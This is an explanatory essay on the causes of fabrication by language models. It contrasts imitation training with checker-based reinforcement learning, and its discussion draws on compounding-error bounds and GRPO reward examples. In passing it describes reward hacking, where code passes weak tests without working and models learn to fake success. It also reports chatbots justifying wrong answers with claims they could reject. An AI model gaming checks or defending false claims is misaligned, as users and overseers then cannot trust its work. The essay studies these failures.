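# Why grounded rewards may reduce fabrication by language models, compared with imitation training

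## Imitation training, grounded rewards and fabrication

Large language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. They sometimes produce invented facts in the same confident tone as true ones, which researchers usually call hallucination. Researchers disagree about what causes it and whether training that checks a model's answers against the world would eliminate it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give examples of fabrication in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, with a university and a year, and all the titles and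 years were wrong. DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, gave the believable title "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005.

Those models date from the spring of 2025 or earlier. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking newer models in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer. ChatGPT's was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and Claude's described an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange.

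### What counts as fabrication

A fabrication is a specific, confident statement that a model makes without an adequate basis, such as an invented date, source or test result. A model that answers the birthday question with "September 30" without having learned the date is fabricating. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a vague but defensible answer.

Whether a statement counts as fabrication depends on the basis for it, not on whether it is false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the first Kalai paper, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which excludes lucky guesses. A model that gives "September 10" as a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, but it is guessing whether or not the date is correct. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and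 reports, comes closer to the sense needed here by defining a hallucination as content that lacks support under the task's stated frame of reference.

Fabrication differs from an ordinary reasoning error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contained everything needed for the right answer, which is one, but the model miscounted. Kalai and colleagues count this as a hallucination too, but Yu and colleagues distinguish unsupported premises from invalid inferences. The distinction is useful because the two errors need different fixes. Better counting would correct the number of Ds, but more careful reasoning can't produce a birthday that the model never learned.

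A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training data. Web text contains many errors and half-truths, and a model that repeats a popular misconception has a basis for it, though a bad one. Cleaning the data would reduce these errors but would not end fabrication, because Kalai and colleagues show that models make errors even when the training text contains no false statements. They also prove a lower bound on the error rate, based on the share of facts that appear only once in the training text.

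Deception is harder to distinguish from fabrication, because a lie and a fabrication can be the same sentence. Yu and colleagues use the word "deception" only when there is evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation. A false answer isn't such evidence, whether the model sticks to it or contradicts it a minute later. To support a claim of deception, a researcher would have to test whether the model had access to the right information, or change its incentives and see whether the answer changes. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave fall far short of that standard and look like random guesses.

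The model could instead have abstained, for example by saying "I don't know". To do this well, it needs some measure of what it doesn't know. This is usually discussed in terms of calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

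A well-calibrated model can still fabricate. If a model gives each date a probability of 1/365 of being a stranger's birthday, it is well calibrated. But if it then picks a date and writes "He was born on 15 June", the sentence doesn't show that the date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Whether guessing raises the model's expected score depends on how the test is scored. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention some value *t* in between, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*, which Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold. Most tests give abstentions 0, so the threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

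### Learning by imitation

Imitation training means training a model to give high probability to text that others wrote. The largest part of it is pretraining, on enormous quantities of text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss, the number that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a whole text the losses add up:

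$$L = -\sum_i \log \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the token at position *i* and $\hat{p}$ is the model's probability. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred.

This formula has no term for truth. The loss is calculated the same way for a date in a carefully checked obituary and a misprinted date in a gossip column. OpenAI notes that pretraining attaches no "true/false" labels to statements, and that the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. Training favors true statements only indirectly, to the extent that people write them often and in predictable ways. This indirect effect is fairly large, and models rarely get a country's capital wrong, for example.

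Human writers nearly always follow the words "was born on" with a date, and almost never say they don't know it. If a model hasn't seen an obscure person's birthday in training, it therefore minimizes its expected loss by spreading its probability across the days of the year. Its loss is then about 5.9 (the natural logarithm of 365) when the true date appears. The loss would be far higher if the model put nearly all its probability on "I don't know".

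Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes after pretraining. It keeps the same loss and changes only the text, so that the model now imitates example answers to questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers turn raw models into assistants, illustrates this. A raw pretrained model may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web, while a fine-tuned model answers that it is Paris. Other models can also write the example answers. One open recipe described in the textbook used about a million examples, most of them generated by models such as GPT-4o.

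### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself. It takes a question *x*, samples an answer *y*, and some procedure returns a reward *r*. Training adjusts the model so as to raise the reward it can expect over its own answers:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model, treated as a probability distribution over answers. Developers often subtract a penalty if the model differs too much from the one they started with, although Lambert notes that many recent training runs for reasoning omit it.

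A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, 64 times in the original work, and each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average of the group:

$$A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the advantages without changing their sign. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model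 learns nothing from the question. Lambert says this is why many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

If all eight answers to the birthday question are wrong dates, they all score zero, and training leaves the model's tendency to guess unchanged. If one date is right by chance, it gets an advantage of 0.875 and the other seven answers get −0.125, including any honest "I don't know". Checking answers against the truth therefore doesn't automatically teach a model to abstain, because that depends on the reward for abstaining.

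*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for this kind of training. The model writes its own answers, and a program scores them. The checker is that program, or any other procedure that decides whether an answer earns the reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes RLVR combined with GRPO, where the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO itself does not guarantee that rewarded answers are true, because it needs only numerical rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, those rewards came from a trained reward model.

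### How grounded is a reward?

The phrase "grounded rewards" comes from the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which uses it for "signals that arise from the environment itself". The essay contrasts these signals with "human prejudgement", where an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. People can also supply grounded rewards. For example, a user who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty supplies one, while an expert who approves of the recipe after only reading it is prejudging.

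Silver and Sutton worried mainly that an agent that learns from raters cannot discover strategies the raters fail to appreciate, which limits its ability. Applying this idea to fabrication goes beyond their argument and requires a narrower definition of a grounded reward. Their long list of grounded signals includes "likes" as well as exam results and energy consumption. A like is an event in the world, but it records approval, and a charming falsehood can get many likes. For fabrication, a reward should count as grounded only if it depends on what is true in the world or in a formal system, not on whether the answer looks good to a judge.

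The rewards in use differ in how well they meet that standard, and approval meets it least. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains against those predictions. Sometimes another language model does the judging. A judge who looks up a date in an answer can mark it down if it is false, but without that check a false date can look as good as a true one. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

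A reward based on a reference answer is more grounded. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, so fluency no longer helps. But the reward is only as good as the stored answer, which a person or a model wrote. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent that learned to match expert answers from a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms.

Execution and proof are at the top of the scale. The checker runs the model's code, or passes its proof to a program that verifies every step, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. AlphaProof, a system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. But the reward still covers only what the checker examines, and a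 program can pass weak tests without doing what it was meant to do, which is a form of reward hacking. These checks also work for only a narrow range of questions. For example, someone has to look up Adam Kalai's birthday because no program can derive it.

### Two changes at once

A developer who moves from SFT to RLVR changes two things at once. The model trains on text it produced itself (on-policy) instead of other people's text, and a checker tests what it produces. If the model then fabricates less, either change could be the reason.

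Some methods fall between imitation training and training with grounded rewards, and *DeepSeekMath* compares them by where the training text comes from and what scores it. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, the SFT model writes answers, a rule discards the wrong ones, and the model imitates the rest. An online variant draws the answers from the current model instead of the frozen SFT version. In a trial with a small model (1.3 billion parameters) on two maths benchmarks, the online variant did no better early in training but was clearly ahead later. GRPO, which makes wrong answers less likely instead of only discarding them, did better still. These results are maths scores, and it would be rash to infer a rate of fabrication from them. In RLHF, by contrast, the model trains on its own text with no check against the world.

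Most published comparisons are less controlled. Yu and colleagues note that data, rewards and optimisation often change together, so a label such as "SFT+RL" doesn't show which part of the training caused the result. This may partly explain why the findings conflict. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that Yao and colleagues found less hallucination after SFT followed by RLVR, and more after either stage alone, whereas Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after SFT.

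Researchers therefore disagree about why imitation leads to fabrication and whether grounded rewards would reduce it. The proposed causes are errors that compound as a model continues its own text, imitation of answers whose writers had information the model lacks, and rare facts combined with scores that reward guessing. Grounded rewards might reduce fabrication, move it to claims that no checker can test, or teach models to fake success.

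## Compounding errors as the cause

During imitation training, a model always continues text by another author, but when it writes its own answer, it continues text it has produced itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the model writes a wrong token, it has to continue a text unlike the ones it trained on, and may make more errors as a result. If this were the main cause of fabrication, most invented claims would start as small errors that led to larger ones, and the remedy would be to let models train on their own mistakes.

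### From one slip to many

The idea is older than large language models. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert, such as steering in a racing game from recordings of a human player. A good player stays on the track, so the recordings contain little about how to get back onto it. A program that copies the player almost perfectly can still drift off once, and from then on it is in places the recordings don't cover.

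How bad can this get? Suppose the expert never errs, the task has *T* steps and each wrong step costs 1. Suppose also that in the situations the expert gets into, the learner errs with probability *e* at each step. Until its first mistake the learner is in exactly those situations, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step *t* is at most *e*. After that there is no guarantee, and at worst every step from *t* to the end is wrong, which costs *T* − *t* + 1. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

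$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e\,(T-t+1) \;=\; e\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; e\,T^2$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the sum is 50.5. The looser bound, *eT*², is 100, or every step, and also covers learners whose errors cluster. For example, a learner might always get the first of 100 steps wrong but get the other 99 right if it were still on the expert's path. Its average error rate is also 1%, but it may get all 100 steps wrong.

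*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example of this growth, by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts the next symbol of a sequence. Its formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 symbols at an error rate of 1%. This happens if one slip makes all later symbols wrong until a second slip happens to put them right.

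The same paper proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then does the task itself, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner encountered. The learner retrains on the recordings and all the expert's labels so far, and the cycle repeats.

A learner trained like this makes at most *uTe* more mistakes than the expert. Here *T* is the number of steps, *e* is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, and *u* is the most mistakes one wrong step can add, counting itself, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof compares runs in which the learner hands over to the expert after no steps, one step, two steps and so on. Each extra step the learner takes adds at most *u* times *e* mistakes. If a wrong step leads to no further mistakes, *u* is 1, and an error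 rate of 1% means about one mistake in 100 steps instead of up to 100.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. A 1% error rate is harder to reach in the situations the learner itself encounters, which include those caused by its own mistakes. And if a mistake can't be undone, *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes the two bounds the same. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that in the worst case, even algorithms that can query the expert do no better than plain imitation.

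For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the step is the next token. No human author is available to continue each of the model's partly wrong paragraphs correctly, but reinforcement learning is a rough substitute because it also trains the model on its own output. If compounding errors are the cause of fabrication, training this way should reduce it even when the reward isn't grounded. The most direct test is on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects text written by the model being trained.

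### LeCun's formula

The best-known version of the argument for language models comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), *e* is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With *e* = 0.01, this is about 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. LeCun concludes in the slides that such models "cannot be made factual" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He was still calling the models "doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

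The algebra is right, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant across tokens, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The first is false for text. After "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of", almost any model will get the next word right, while after "was born on" it may be guessing among 365 days. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun concedes that the second is a strong assumption.

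LeCun's formula resembles the quadratic bound, but it assumes that errors are independent. If each token independently has a 1% chance of error, an answer of 100 tokens contains one error on average, not 50 or 100. The chance of a perfect answer is low only because all 100 tokens must be correct, and it is just as low for a person with the same error rate. In Ross and Bagnell's argument, by contrast, one error makes the next more likely. Evidence that errors lead to more errors therefore supports their argument and contradicts the independence that LeCun's formula assumes.

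The formula also implies that a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model go much further without a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve it for length. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. They also tested how many numbers models could look up in a list and add in one go while getting the right total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, which on LeCun's assumptions is an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

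### Do errors breed errors?

The early evidence comes from machine translation. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English models on medical texts and tested them on law, software, film subtitles and the Koran. Two native German speakers looked for translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. These made up 33% to 35% of the translations on the unfamiliar subjects and 1% to 2% on medical text. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it."

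Wang and Sennrich then trained the models further on their own output. A model produced four candidate translations of a sentence, and training favored those that overlapped more with a human reference translation. On unfamiliar subjects, hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for another. Before this extra training, the model gave the right translation a clearly higher probability than a random medical sentence only in the first few words. Later in the sentence the two probabilities were about the same, so once a translation had started wrongly, the model had little tendency to correct it. This may explain why the extra training helped.

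This is good evidence that exposure bias plays some part, but about four fifths of the hallucinations remained. The unfamiliar subject had a much larger effect. The improvement could have come from the reward rather than from training on the model's own text.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US state ever had a senator who went to a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Each question takes several steps to answer, but the models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" (GPT-4 did so 95.67% of the time). They were often wrong, and then justified the wrong answer. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but in a separate conversation it said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

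When shown their false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. So the models usually had the knowledge to reject these claims, but made them anyway to support the answer they had already given in their first word. They made far fewer errors when asked to think step by step, answering every senator question correctly and getting at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. But in about 95% of the answers it still got wrong, GPT-4 made false claims that it could reject when shown them separately.

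Zhang and colleagues chose questions that would bring this behavior out, and both models are long out of date. Reasoning models now work through a problem before answering, which removes the premature "Yes", but the same pattern appears in their reasoning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, gave 2,500 problems to two small Qwen3 models, one of them a reasoning model. A larger model found the step where each incorrect solution went wrong and, if that step contained a factual error, rewrote the fact as a separate question. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, the small model answered that question correctly.

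That figure shows that context can make a model get something wrong that it could otherwise get right. It doesn't show that an earlier error caused the mistake, since the text before the bad step may have been correct but long or distracting. The problems came from a dataset that Hu and colleagues also use for training in mathematics, where obscure facts seldom matter, so the share of errors due to missing knowledge is bound to be low.

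*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines 484 wrong solutions to maths problems by four models. It classifies 89% as cases in which the model built on an early wrong commitment and never recovered from it. The share was 93% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest, GPT-OSS-120B. But the sample leaves out solutions in which the model made an early mistake, fixed it and reached the right answer, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of how often early mistakes lead to wrong answers.

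### Why a model would believe itself

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) offers a reason why a model's own words so strongly affect what it writes next. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from recordings of the expert, but the recordings leave out what the expert was told. The model learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

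When the model has to choose for itself, it picks box 1 at random, as the expert seemed to do. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because in the recordings whoever opened box 1 found the prize. The correct probability is 50%. The model has treated its own guess as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's choice was. In terms of probability, it conditions on the action when it should treat the action as an intervention, which gives no information about where the prize already was.

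The same should hold for text. When a human author gives a dissertation title, the title usually exists, so a reader can infer other things from it. A model that has invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation can then infer a plausible university and year as if someone had looked the title up. This would explain why fabrications are often coherent. But Ortega and colleagues also show that the delusion disappears if the model can see everything the expert saw, so the error starts with information the model lacks and then spreads.

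### What reasoning training changed

Sinha and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment on how errors lead to more errors. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns.

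Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To test whether longer text alone caused this, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, and the largest were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning, which also appeared in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of 2025.

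Reinforcement learning had trained Qwen3 models to think before answering. With this reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong. This result most favors the compounding view, since reinforcement learning looks like the remedy that Ross and his coauthors would have recommended.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the reasoning models avoided self-conditioning. Reinforcement learning may have made them aim at the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the cause may be that these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns and work out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Self-conditioning also shrank when the researchers deleted the earlier history for models without reasoning. Prompting a model to check its own answers or to reason did not fully solve the problem.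 The experiment therefore shows that self-conditioning can be fixed, but not that the reward fixed it. The errors were also mistakes in arithmetic and lookup, not invented facts.

### When errors do not grow

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show when imitation avoids it. Suppose a learner sees *n* demonstrations of *T* steps each, chooses from a set of possible policies Π, and can earn at most *R* on the whole task. Up to constants, its expected shortfall compared with the expert is then

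$$\frac{R\,T\,\log|\Pi|}{n}\ \ \text{(older analysis)} \qquad\qquad \frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}\ \ \text{(log loss)}$$

If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *T*, so the older bound grows with the square of *T*, while the newer one grows only in proportion to *T*. If the whole task earns a fixed amount, the newer bound doesn't depend on *T*.

The improvement comes from the log loss, the loss language models train on. It is summed over a whole demonstration, so it limits the chance of ever leaving the expert's path. A 1% chance of straying at some point in 100 steps leads to at most one mistake on average, whereas a 1% chance at every step can lead to dozens. Ross and Bagnell's result still holds, because it takes the error rate per step as given.

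The better bound holds under three conditions. First, the model must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Second, the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, which human writers don't. If the expert varies and points are given at every step, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although log loss restores linear growth if mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense that DAgger requires. Third, the set Π must contain the expert. To cover facts, Π must be very large, which weakens the bound. A set that allows for every possible birthday of a million strangers has a log|Π| of at least 5.9 million, and more demonstrations won't help unless they mention those birthdays.

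In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse relative to the expert as the tasks got longer. Foster and colleagues found much the same in a simplified test on generated text, though they call those results more nuanced. They also accept that imitation is often unstable in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to capture. So longer tasks alone don't make an imitator fail, but one in unfavorable conditions can still go badly wrong.

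Errors also matter less if the model can fix them. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that a model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error can then fall as well as rise, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. Miranda suggests modelling this as movement between two states, on track and off track. If a model slips with probability 0.01 at each step and recovers with probability 0.1, the probability that it is off track levels off at about 9% as the text gets longer. Without recovery, that probability climbs towards 100%.

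It is less clear how often models recover from their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because the stronger model's errors were harder to correct.

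*PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on science and coding questions with a false premise inserted. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average than with a true premise, and larger models often lost more. The smallest Qwen2.5 model lost 4.0 points and the largest lost 8.0. Larger models also corrected the premise more often, but models rarely corrected it and then reached the right answer. These results probably understate what models can do. GPT-5.2, which lost 16.9 points, wrote answers of about 45 tokens on average, which leaves hardly any room to reconsider. The false premise also came from outside, and a model may have good reason to accept a user's premise when it would question its own.

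Training can improve recovery from errors, but *ReflectPO* (2026) notes that rewards for the final result guide the detection and repair of errors only indirectly. It adds training signals aimed at recovery itself. Agents trained this way could find and fix their own errors "to some extent".

According to Yu and colleagues, there is limited or mixed evidence that unchecked claims accumulate in reasoning, since longer reasoning brings more chances both to make errors and to correct them. They say an error has spread only if a later claim depends on it, not if it is merely repeated. Few of the studies above meet this standard. Sinha and colleagues come closest because they changed the history and observed the effect.

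### The invented birthday

Compounding errors do not explain the simplest kind of fabrication. When DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July, it had made no earlier mistake that could compound, and the answer was wrong within its first few tokens. For a task of one step, *eT*² and *eT* both equal *e*, so training on the model's own mistakes does not improve the bound. Compounding arguments start from a given error rate and derive its consequences. Here the error rate itself needs explaining, and rare facts are a better place to look for its cause.

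Beginning a sentence that only a date can finish commits a model to giving a date, much as opening with "Yes" committed Zhang and colleagues' chatbots to an answer. A defender of the compounding-errors explanation could call this the first error, but "He was born on" is true of everyone and common in human writing. A model that continues it is in a familiar context and still guesses. A chance to reconsider would not help much either. GPT-4 could reject 13 as a factor of 9677 because it could do the division, but a model that never learned a birthday has nothing to check its guess against.

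Compounding errors are a good explanation when a model defends a wrong answer with claims it would otherwise reject. They also explain drift in long tasks and some of the elaborate detail that models add to an invented title or name. But a long answer full of false claims may have another cause. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), which examines biographies written by language models, considers error propagation alongside two rival explanations. One is that models handle long texts less well. The other is that a model states what it knows best first, then runs out of reliable facts and fills the remaining space with less reliable ones. In that case, the tenth false claim in a biography is a separate invention, such as a birthday, rather than a consequence of the first.

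## Imitating knowledge the model lacks as the cause

In the example of the prize and the frog, the learner went wrong because the expert knew which box held the prize and the learner didn't. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point about chatbots in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. The people who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't have the same knowledge as the model that copies those answers. A model that copies answers based on knowledge it lacks may learn to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. It could then invent a birthday even if it had made no earlier mistake.

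### The argument

In the lecture, as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as a store of connected facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model how to use the store. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so it learns to answer from its store. If the data also includes a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never come across the film, then training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to produce a title even when it has none stored.

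Later that month, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg spelled out the reasoning in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). His argument covers only questions that a model must answer from memory, not requests to summarise a text or write a story. People write example answers from their own knowledge, which differs from the model's, and nobody has a list of what the model's knowledge contains. If the model has the knowledge an answer requires, copying the example teaches it to recall facts when asked. If it doesn't, it may memorise that one answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. Goldberg concludes that "supervised training teaches the model to lie", although a model that guesses like this is fabricating, not deceiving.

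The mismatch can also make a model withhold knowledge it has. If a writer answers "I don't know" in an example because they lack the knowledge, a model that has it learns to withhold the answer. Both problems arise when one model generates the training examples for another. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT had knowledge they lacked. Goldberg added that they might also learn to abstain on questions they could have answered, because ChatGPT had abstained.

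Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in 2021, in the post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Let *h* be something the writer knew and the model doesn't, and let *x* be the text. A perfect imitator gives the text the probability

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is the same as guessing *h* and then writing as if the guess were an observed fact, as the learner did with the prize. The model's text doesn't indicate that *h* was a guess.

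### Two demonstrations that look alike

Suppose an annotator writes two fine-tuning examples, one giving Albert Einstein's birthday as 14 March and the other giving Anna Berg's, an imaginary chemist whom the web hardly mentions, as 2 October. The annotator looked up both dates and both are right, so nothing in the examples distinguishes them. But before fine-tuning, the model already gives Einstein's date with a probability of 95%. For Berg, it answers "I don't know" with a probability of 30% and spreads the other 70% evenly over 365 dates.

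The imitation loss on Einstein's date is only 0.05, so training changes little. The loss on Berg's date is much larger, and it has two parts:

$$-\ln\frac{0.7}{365} \;=\; -\ln 0.7 \;-\; \ln\frac{1}{365} \;\approx\; 0.36 + 5.90$$

The model can remove the 5.90 only by memorising Berg's birthday, which doesn't help it predict anyone else's. But if it learns never to say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday, that removes the 0.36, and the model will then also guess for every other stranger.

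Now suppose the model answers each question eight times and is trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct date, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong date. For Einstein, seven answers are correct and one is wrong, so the average reward is 0.75. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25, and the wrong one has −1.75. For Berg, six answers are wrong dates and two are "I don't know", so the average is −0.75. Each "I don't know" has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong date has −0.25. The same reward rule therefore reinforces answering about Einstein and abstaining about Berg, without anyone needing to know in advance which birthday the model knew.

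The annotator's dates are still useful, because the checker scores the answers against them. Goldberg proposed using human answers this way, with another model judging whether the sampled answer means the same as the human one.

The example works only because wrong dates score lower than abstaining and because the model sometimes abstains. If a model never says "I don't know", the reward can't reinforce that answer. Goldberg noted this problem and suggested some supervised training on "I don't know" answers before reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses this order in two of its three training setups.

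One of Goldberg's readers objected that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the SFT model hallucinated less than the model trained with RLHF. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. InstructGPT's reward was based on human approval, so the comparison is weak evidence about grounded rewards either way. Schulman said that RLHF relied on "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that annotators sometimes lacked the information to verify a claim.

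### Blind guesses

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a testable prediction. A model can't work out the right answer to an unfamiliar question, but it can still lower its loss by learning whatever response does best on average over all the unfamiliar examples:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

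Here *L* is the training loss and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward function for example *i*. The result is a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question. If models fall back on this guess, changing only the unfamiliar training examples should change how they answer new questions they know nothing about.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. One copy was trained on target answers spread evenly over the four letters. For a second copy, the target answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both copies favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached an even spread over the four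 letters and the second's approached an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

They then used trivia questions with short written answers. A model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. The researchers trained another model on the same number of "I don't know" labels but assigned them at random, and how often it abstained was unrelated to how familiar the question was. So to teach a model when to say "I don't know", the labels have to be attached to questions that this particular model can't answer.

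The researchers also trained models with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, giving a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for abstaining was also −3, and abstained when it was 0. The reward favored this behavior in each case, because a random guess among four letters earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

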